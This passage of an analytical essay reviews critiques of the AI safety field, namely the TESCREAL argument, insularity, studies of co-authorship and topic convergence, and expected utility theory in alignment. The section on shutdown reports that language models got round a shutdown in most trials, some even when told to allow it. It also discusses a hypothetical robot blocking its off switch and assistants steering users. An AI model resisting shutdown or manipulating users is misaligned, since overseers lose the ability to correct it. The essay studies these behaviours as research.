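She also asks what everyone stands to lose if the community is wrong, and says its leading figures never have to discuss this. The question fits into an expected-value calculation, which should count wasted careers and money as possible outcomes. She also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, although neglectedness was one of the original reasons for recommending it. Someone who accepts the 80,000 Hours criteria should take that seriously too.

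### An argument from ancestry

The same issue of First Monday included a much harsher paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the critic who had worked on an early draft of "Democratising Risk". Its title refers to the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians are an early and mostly libertarian group of transhumanists, singularitarians expect machine intelligence to escape human control, and cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

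DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper as an answer to the question of why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists in twentieth-century Britain and America wanted to improve the human species by controlling who had children.
2. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving the species but hoped to do it with technology.
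3. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or alongside it, and the founders of the leading AI companies took from them the idea that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction.
4. The prejudices of the eugenicists therefore survive in the race to build such machines, and talk of "safety" helps the companies avoid accountability.

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains what oil companies do but only about half of what AI companies do. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had long been involved in these circles before they started the company. Torres said that AI safety had also "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", in which Torres had spent ten years, partly working on AI safety.

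The third step is well supported as history, but the fourth does not follow from it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation and regression partly to advance eugenics, and researchers now use those methods to show that a hiring algorithm discriminates against women. An idea's origin is a good reason to check whether its old assumptions remain. It can also explain why researchers in a field ask some questions and not others, such as why early writers on AI safety said far more about superintelligence than about the low-paid workers who label training data. But judging whether a present-day experiment on deceptive models is sound, or whether it treats people unequally, requires examining the experiment.

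Shared intellectual ancestors also predict very little about what people do now. The TESCREAL bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the AI race, and the executives competing in it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. It helps explain where the executives got the idea of superintelligence, but doesn't help predict which of them will slow down.

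Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. The essay appeared decades before effective altruism existed, which makes it harder to accept Torres's claim that without these ideologies hardly anyone would now be talking about artificial general intelligence.

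Ahmed's approach is more useful here because a safety institute can change its practices but not its origins. It can, for example, hire a sociologist, send its papers to hostile reviewers or stop recruiting through one careers website.

### Why safety research grew up outside universities

The community that Ahmed and her colleagues described barely responded to their paper. Somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish, and the post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not find its main point, the poster replied that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting. The reader had a point, since the abstract lists what the team studied but includes little about what they found, so the small response does not prove that the community is insular.

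Transformer's article on insularity discusses this much more fully, and its history of the field suggests that safety researchers did not simply choose isolation. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Anyone who had waited for a university department to approve of the subject would have lost years, and effective altruist donors were willing to fund the work when hardly anyone else was.

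This is a good defence of what happened in the 2000s and 2010s, but a weaker one now that alignment is popular with students and several governments fund it. Today's researchers tend to defend their publishing habits by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and so many overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots that one of the main conferences has condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before peer review.

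Speed doesn't explain everything. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary machine learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said that they did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The Alignment Forum admits new members once existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. An independent researcher choosing people for his team told Transformer that taking someone he knew was much easier, since he would have to vet a stranger. This is sensible for each hire, but if everyone does it, people without connections have trouble getting in.

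Insularity has caused some identifiable problems. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of scientists compares studies of "scheming" AI systems with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon wrote most of the papers on scheming. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the danger seriously.

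Funding and personal relationships also overlap. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR began as part of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now works on AI safety for the US government and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought everyone was handling such ties in good faith.

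Moving research into companies would not fix these problems. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of lawyers and communications staff who checked papers mainly for how they would make the company look. Another said the company demanded far less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Independent non-profits at least avoid the pressure to protect a company's image.

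One reader who replied to Transformer thought that people who mostly talk to one another forget how to talk to anyone else. The reader complained of raw technical papers, appeals to billions of future lives and too few human stories, and thought climate scientists had done better. If the reader is right, reliance on expected value comes partly from insularity, because adding up future lives mainly persuades people who already accept the method.

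### Whether the community crowds out other concerns

Many critics say that the AI safety community's warnings about existential risk draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "Distraction Argument" and reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, gives influence to executives who want to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

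They find little support for the first part. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in one year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased fear. More investment could also pay for research into present harms. Technology executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his affiliation.

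Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown this effect, but nobody has ruled it out. Ahmed made a more specific version of the claim on Overthink, saying that officials have limited time and that worries about AI-made bioweapons, which shaped part of an American executive order, took energy away from more everyday regulation. One could test this by finding out what those officials had planned to do instead, but she offers no such evidence.

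The effect on donations is just as uncertain. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly survey of these donors, finds that they focus unusually heavily on technical problems and pay less attention to social ones. This supports the charge that the community is narrow, but it doesn't show that the community draws money away from AI ethics. That depends on where the money would otherwise have gone, and many effective altruists might have given it to other causes, such as malaria nets.

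### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records make it possible to test part of the charge. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

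They scored authors in the same way and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined two authors from the same community, a tendency sociologists call homophily. The figure was 73.5 per cent for links involving safety authors and 68.2 per cent for links involving ethics authors.

It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. It is possible because a link across the divide counts once in the overall total, but counts against both communities. For every 1,000 links between two safety authors, the percentages imply 361 links across the divide and 773 between two ethics authors. The overall share is then

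(1,000 + 773) ÷ (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1 per cent

With these totals, about 51 per cent of links would stay within one community if people ignored the divide. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore suggests real separation, but it has two problems.

The arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, but 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers are mixed. Leaving out the mixed authors would not give these results, because someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have put each mixed author on one side, without explaining how. Two people who both work on fairness and on attacks against chatbots would then count as evidence of insularity if they lean the same way.

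The other problem is that an author's label comes from the same papers as her co-authorship links. Suppose Ana and Ben have written two papers together and nothing else. Their scores are identical, so they always get the same label. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose their co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers, so it cannot correct for this. A better test would label each author by the papers she wrote without the co-author in question.

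The share of mixed authors is hard to interpret as well. If authors with two papers had picked both at random from the collection, then

1 − (0.446² + 0.459²) = 59 per cent

of them would be mixed, because 44.6 per cent of the papers are pure safety and 45.9 per cent are pure ethics. Authors with more than two papers would be mixed even more often. The actual 51 per cent therefore shows that people specialise, though much less than they would in two closed camps.

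### Bridges between the two fields

The abstract of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also states that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the results are about authors. The distance between two authors is the number of steps in the shortest chain of co-authors linking them. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appear in 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics.

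When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the share was still 86.4 per cent. A few people in any research network have very many co-authors, and most short chains pass through them. The result therefore reflects how scientists collaborate much more than anything particular to safety and ethics. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the share to 50.8 per cent, against 47.5 per cent with shuffled labels, so the real bridges were no more fragile than the random ones.

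Distance shows a more interesting pattern. The table gives the percentage of pairs of authors who are connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five and seven steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Safety authors are close to one another and ethics authors are scattered, so the two groups do not look equally closed. This pattern fits Ahmed's description of a tight-knit community, but it may also arise because technical machine learning papers tend to have more authors than papers in philosophy or law.

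The keywords create a further difficulty, because "interpretability", "human feedback" and "testing" count towards safety, while "transparency" and "deepfakes" count towards ethics. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords alone gave false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model, which agreed closely with two human readers, removed most of the irrelevant papers, but whether a paper counted as safety or ethics still depended on the keywords.

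A paper about making image classifiers resistant to attack could count as safety research even if its authors had never heard of effective altruism. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where much of the community Ahmed described publishes. So the divide that Roytburg and Miller measured differs somewhat from the one the sociologists described, and the most insular researchers may not appear in their data.

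### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared papers by subject instead of by author. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so they took 383 papers from their own earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 selected organisations and some individual researchers.

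They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As a simplified example, suppose two numbers represent each abstract: how much of it is about algorithms and how much is about people. If the average ethics abstract is (1, 3), a safety abstract about training robots might be (3, 1), with a similarity of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. One about chatbots that flatter their users might be (2, 2), with a similarity of 8 ÷ (√8 × √10), or about 0.89.

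Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety abstracts have become more similar to the average ethics abstract over the years, while ethics abstracts have not moved towards safety in the same way. They suggest that the two fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may just be making prose more uniform. If that were the whole explanation, ethics abstracts should have moved too, so subject matter probably plays some part.

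Even so, the average could have shifted without anyone changing their mind, simply because the set of safety papers includes work from institutions that did not exist a few years ago, such as the British government's institute. *What Is AI Safety?* also implies that the abstracts may have changed more than the experiments.

The two researchers also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose. They agreed on the categories, but only one of them assigned the papers, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have chosen differently. The annotator worked through the papers in random order and saw only titles and abstracts. This prevents some kinds of bias, but the wording of a paper usually still reveals its field.

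Both fields study poor explanations, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to help prevent the failure. Ethics papers also frequently use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or assess it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods "almost completely absent" from safety research. Some difference was to be expected because the ethics conferences specifically welcome such work, but near-total absence from 1,780 papers is better evidence of narrowness than anything in the co-authorship records.

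### Attempts to bring the fields together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two fields can treat each other. They can try to discredit each other, ignore each other, share conferences while talking past each other, or work on common problems while being open about their disagreements. They recommend the last, but concede that confrontation may be better where a compromise would let a company look responsible without changing anything.

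The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was set up to bring the fields together, and both pairs of researchers praise it. But in a paper addressed to its members, Roytburg and Miller pointed out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared benchmarks that would require a model to resist attacks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Safety researchers could borrow participatory methods to find out what the "human values" they want to build into machines actually are.

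These proposals answer Ahmed better than a wider definition of AI safety would, because they change who reviews the work and who takes part in it. None of them guarantees agreement, since a safety researcher and a sociologist could write a good paper together and still disagree about whether the next grant should fund work on extinction or on discrimination.

### Whether the critics caused the convergence

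The growing similarity of the abstracts is the best candidate for an effect of the sociological critique on research, but it does poorly on the four checks. The data start in 2018, and Ahmed and her colleagues first circulated their study in November 2023, so their study cannot have caused any convergence before then. Gebru and others had been criticising the field for longer, so the wider critique passes the first check. The second and third checks depend on whether safety researchers cite these critics and give their arguments as reasons. Neither dataset measures this, since Roytburg and Miller deliberately left citations out and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked only at titles and abstracts.

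There are also better explanations for why safety papers now say more about people. The arrival of ChatGPT can explain it, and Swoboda and colleagues used the same event to explain a rise in investment that critics had blamed on talk of extinction. Funding also changed. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public institutes joined a field that had depended largely on one donor. Governments have to answer for the harm AI does now, so their grants would also push researchers to write more about people.

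Safety researchers also learned of their field's insularity from people within it rather than from sociologists. Cremer and Kemp asked for more varied recruitment in 2021, and in 2023 Krueger published a complaint on LessWrong about safety researchers who avoid ordinary conferences.

One document, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), does cite the study and build on it. It proposes a code of conduct for the field and presents part of the code as a remedy for what Ahmed and her colleagues found, a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to document their claims, disclose the results of attempts to find faults in them and share their research materials publicly. As an effect on the wording of a proposal, this passes the first three checks and perhaps the fourth, though worries about unreviewed research were already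 common. The code would change research only if laboratories and non-profits adopted it. Outsiders could then check their results without knowing anyone who works there.

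## Expected utility theory as a model of minds and a target for alignment

People who learn about AI safety from its forums soon encounter the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine will act as if it maximised expected utility. Many researchers have also used expected utility theory to describe an aligned machine as one that learns what people prefer and satisfies those preferences as fully as it can. Critics have attacked both the prediction and the goal, and many of them work on the same technical problems as the people they criticise.

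### Four axioms and a money pump

Both uses of the theory go back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose results may depend on chance. An agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
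- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise at any other odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

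The theorem does not show that any person or machine has such preferences. AI safety researchers added an argument, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2007, that a very capable machine would have them. An agent that violates the axioms can be exploited, they argued, and such a machine would not leave itself open to exploitation.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes she has her original offer back and is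 $60 poorer.

### The egg and the wedding album

Her preferences are circular, and few people would defend them. Completeness is much easier to doubt. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may not prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make you prefer that pile. If you still don't prefer the egg with the extra dollar, you have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

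A dealer can try to exploit the gap in two steps. You own the egg, and he offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg, so you may well accept. He then offers to swap the egg back for the album and a dollar. You don't prefer keeping the album to paying a dollar for the egg, so you may accept again, which leaves you with the egg you started with and one dollar less.

Thornley's answer is a rule against choosing any option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. When you took the album, you turned down the chance to have the egg without paying a fee. Having the egg and paying a fee is worse, so you refuse the second trade and keep the album. You never preferred the egg to the album, so you have lost nothing by your own standards.

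The rule never makes you act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming. Suppose you gave up A and now have to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule forbids B, which goes against your preferences only if C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than what you gave up, and anyone who looked ahead would have kept A. If you don't know which trades are coming, a loss might result from ignorance rather than a fault in your preferences.

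Incomplete preferences therefore don't make exploitation inevitable, and an agent that has them does not maximise any utility function. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Suppose two people own the same album, and the dealer offers each of them an egg for a dollar. One gave up an egg a minute ago, while the other found the album in the attic. Their options are identical, but under Thornley's rule, only the first must refuse. This looks odd if reasons for action concern only the future, but people often let the past guide them when they keep a promise or stick to a plan.

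The dispute matters less for AI than for the theory of rationality. Gustafsson wants to show which preferences are rational, and he considers it irrelevant whether anyone will ever encounter a money pump. A prediction about machines requires showing that they will in fact have complete preferences, but a machine that can remember which options it has turned down can easily avoid this pump without them.

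### What the theory predicts about machines

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest critique of utility theory in alignment. It draws on the philosopher Adam Bales's point that perfect coherence could demand a great deal of a machine and bring it little benefit. For example, suppose the three directors on a company's board rank three plans differently: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By majority vote, the board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Boards still vote by majority in competitive markets, presumably because outsiders seldom get the chance to exploit such cycles by charging them for each switch between plans.

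Coherence also takes computing power. For many utility functions, no agent can work out the best choice in a reasonable time, so even a very capable machine might only approximate it. It is still plausible that training will make machines more coherent wherever incoherence hurts their performance, but this is a weaker prediction and far from proven.

The theory also predicts almost nothing by itself, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The academic's swaps, for example, maximise a function that gives its highest score to making exactly those three swaps in that order. Predictions about a machine come from assumptions about what its utility function contains.

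*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would shut the model down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

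A machine that maximises the number of problems solved should resist shutdown, while one that maximises obedience should resist only when its orders are unclear. Both maximise utility, so expected utility theory could have accommodated either result.

### Machines without a preference about shutdown

Thornley also saw a use for incomplete preferences. Suppose a delivery robot expects to make ten more deliveries if it stays on, but only two if someone presses its off switch, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 deliveries. Blocking the switch cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent and raises the expected number to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so a robot that maximises expected deliveries will block it. A robot that valued being switched off more than staying on would press the switch itself.

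An exactly indifferent robot would have no reason to do either, but one extra delivery would end its indifference. A preferential gap survives such small improvements, just as an extra dollar did not decide between the egg and the album. Thornley therefore proposed training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such a robot would rather make ten deliveries in an hour than two, but has no preference between any hour of work and any day of work.

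Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on this proposal, trained small agents on grids where they collect coins and can press a button to postpone the end of the game. The agents' reward encourages them to vary how long they play. One of the two scores is for neutrality, where Pr(l) is the probability that a game has length l:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game nine times in ten scores about 0.47. The usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

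Thorstad, who wrote the critique of the calculated value of preventing extinction, objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss in performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and ten in the long one. If it chooses between them at random and plays each perfectly, it gets full marks for usefulness but averages 5.5 coins instead of ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss would matter most for machines that ought to keep themselves running. For example, a warehouse robot should not neglect to recharge itself half the time.

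Thorstad also doubts that the danger is great enough to justify the drawbacks of Thornley's design. He argues that a machine that cares at all about people should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. He compares it to his dog, which drops what it finds on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it. This is a good reply for machines that care about people, but Thornley's design is meant to protect against machines that don't, so its value depends on how likely those are. Thorstad and the people he criticises disagree widely about that likelihood.

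### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant way of thinking about alignment the "preferentist approach". They describe it as a cluster of four theses, and think most researchers accept at least two of them:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and this is the standard by which to design and analyse AI systems.
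3. To align a system with one person, make it satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. To align it with many people, combine their preferences and make it satisfy the total.

The usual version of the first thesis allows for mistakes. The probability that someone makes a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

where β measures how reliably they choose well. If one option has a utility of 1 and the other 0, a person with β = 0 picks the better one half the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. The trouble is that human mistakes are not random. Imagine an employee who has left her pension contributions at the default rate for ten years because she never opened the letter about them. A machine that uses this model will conclude either that she wants a small pension or that she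 doesn't much mind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, which could explain the unopened letter. They also argue that some preferences are incomplete because the values behind them have no common scale. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and a comfortable life in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two. A machine that assigns a number to each option will steer her towards one before she has decided.

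They object to the second thesis, adding to Thornley's argument that expected utility theory does not distinguish good preferences from bad ones. For example, a man who consistently wants his neighbours to suffer can satisfy all four axioms.

Their objection to the third is that people's preferences change, sometimes because of the machine. If an assistant may satisfy whatever its user comes to want, it can succeed by making her want something easy to provide. Limiting it to what she wants now would stop her from outgrowing any of her current preferences. Deciding which changes are legitimate requires some standard other than her preferences.

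The fourth thesis has support from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the machine satisfy the axioms, and the machine must prefer whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

But the theorem doesn't provide the weights. Suppose Ann gives a new road a score of 1 and a park 0, while Bob gives the road 0 and the park 2. With equal weights, the park wins by 2 to 1. If we multiply Ann's scores by three, the road wins by 3 to 2, although she would still make the same choices. Choosing a scale for her therefore involves a judgement about how much her wishes should count, which can't be derived from her preferences.

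### Norms for social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each system with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, admitting when it doesn't know what a user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, respecting the values behind the user's requests and refusing to harm others. Everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. Preferences would still be useful evidence of what people value, but satisfying them would no longer be the goal.

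Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that existing methods already work somewhat like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. These people usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that these methods teach a norm, even though the methods' inventors describe them as satisfying preferences.

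This is persuasive, but it makes their proposal less radical than it first appears. If a reward model can represent a norm as well as a preference, a company can accept the argument and keep its training method. It would have to change what it asks the people who judge the answers, and perhaps whom it asks. For example, if most of these judges don't recognise an insult to a small group, counting every judgement equally will teach the model that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgements of the people the insult would hurt.

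Norms also conflict. An assistant that respects its user's choices and protects other people needs a way to decide how to respond when the user wants to do something mildly dangerous. A utility function makes that trade-off explicit, whereas a list of standards can leave it to whoever interprets the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that when people can't agree, developers might use the norms people would hypothetically agree on, which gives developers a lot of freedom to decide what those norms are.

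### Increasingly coherent language models

Utility theory has a better defence than its critics sometimes suggest. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call its central assumption "wildly successful" in economics, and they grant that a utility function summarises a huge number of preferences compactly. A list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long if complete, and would give no guidance in any situation it left out. They also accept that people are usually willing to put cost, time and comfort on one scale for narrow tasks such as planning a journey.

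Language models provide further evidence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that recent models have broad and coherent systems of values, and that more capable models conform more closely to the axioms, as Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect. This coherence was not guaranteed. If a model chose at random between each pair of three options, its choices would be circular in two of the eight possible patterns, or 25 per cent of the time. A model whose choices are almost never circular across many such sets of options must have something like a stable ranking.

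Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that it is hardly surprising that these models' behavior fits the axioms, because developers train them with methods that build the axioms in. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it cannot rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A.

If they are right, the finding is weak evidence that intelligence itself produces coherence. The finding would still matter, because a model that maximises something because of its training may be just as dangerous as one that does so because it is intelligent, and companies will probably go on using similar training. The explanation is good news for Thornley, since it suggests that different training could produce different preferences. One could test the explanation by comparing models before and after preference training. The reply fails if coherence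 increases with capability even before that training.

The evidence is also less informative about completeness than about transitivity. A model forced to choose between two options will pick one whether it prefers that option, is indifferent, or has a preferential gap. To find a gap, researchers would have to make one option slightly worse and see whether the model's choices change.

### An audit of 94 papers

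Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described the preferentist approach as dominant but did not count how many researchers follow it. Smart and colleagues measured how common it is in the literature by annotating 94 papers on "value alignment". Their group includes Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study of AI safety's epistemic culture, and researchers at Google. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, while 9 per cent relied on principles, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation. In 91 per cent, the researchers did not specify whose values they meant.

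Some of these questions were hard to answer consistently. Two annotators who answered at random, in the proportions the audit reports, would often agree. On whether a paper defines values, for instance, they would agree 0.79² + 0.21² = 67 per cent of the time. The table compares these chance rates with how often pairs of annotators actually agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement by luck | Actual agreement |
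|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define values | 79% | 67% | 75% |
| Treats preferences as values | 82% | 69% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 77% | 84% |

The figure for preferences is the most reliable of the three. The annotators discussed and settled some of their disagreements, but not all. At least one other figure must be wrong. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 were the remaining 23 per cent, there would be about 126 papers, but there were only 94.

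The sample is a more serious limitation. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers: one that introduced a way of training systems on human preferences, two on training helpful and harmless assistants, and one on training models to follow instructions. They collected 576 papers that cite these, ranked them by citations and kept those that were really about values. Researchers who cite work on preference training are likely to use it, so the selection partly explains the high figures. The audit shows what is normal within one influential line of research, but not how common it is across AI safety.

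It also counts as maximising utility some methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would partly excuse. For example, it includes a team that uses a reward model to train a model on judgements of harmlessness, even if the team thinks of harmlessness as a norm.

The audit also cannot show whether the 2024 critique changed anything. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so nearly all came out before their authors could have read it. Ranking by citations makes this worse because it favors older papers, which have had longer to collect them. To measure an effect, someone would have to apply the same questions to papers from 2025 and 2026 and check which ones cite the critique.

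### Where the critique may have had an effect

Thornley's programme is the clearest case of a critique changing research. When a reader of his 2023 post urged him to produce a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences, he replied that he was working on it. His proposal for shutdown appeared in 2024, and experiments with trained agents followed. The work came after his critique and relies on its central claim, that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. It is hard to think of another reason to train an agent to have such preferences. The case passes all four checks, though the first person to change direction was the critic himself.

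Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have since cited Thornley's work and extended the idea from shutdown to changes of task. An assistant that has the goal of scoring well over a whole day has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. It would have no such reason if it had complete preferences within each task but none between tasks. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. Their use of Thornley's idea passes the first three checks, and very probably the fourth, as an effect on a proposal.

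*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game in which a machine receives a person's preferences and an instruction about shutdown, and can block the instruction or cause its own shutdown. Its three conditions are almost the same as Thornley's: the machine should stop when told, neither prevent nor provoke the order, and otherwise do its job well. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a method for testing how AI systems respond to shutdown, cites three papers by Thornley and his collaborators. This is weak evidence of influence, and neither paper shows that a company has trained a commercial model to have preferential gaps.

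Pluralistic alignment, which tries to make systems serve people with different values, looks like a response to the objections about combining preferences, but it began too early for the 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to have caused it. Researchers were training models to find common ground among people who disagree by 2022. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite that work and a 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, and they list critics of the preferentist theses from as early as 2018. Smart and colleagues describe a "pluralist turn" in recent research, which may be part of the wider convergence between safety and ethics papers. They also think that much pluralistic work is still based on the same economic theory, with several sets of preferences in place of one.

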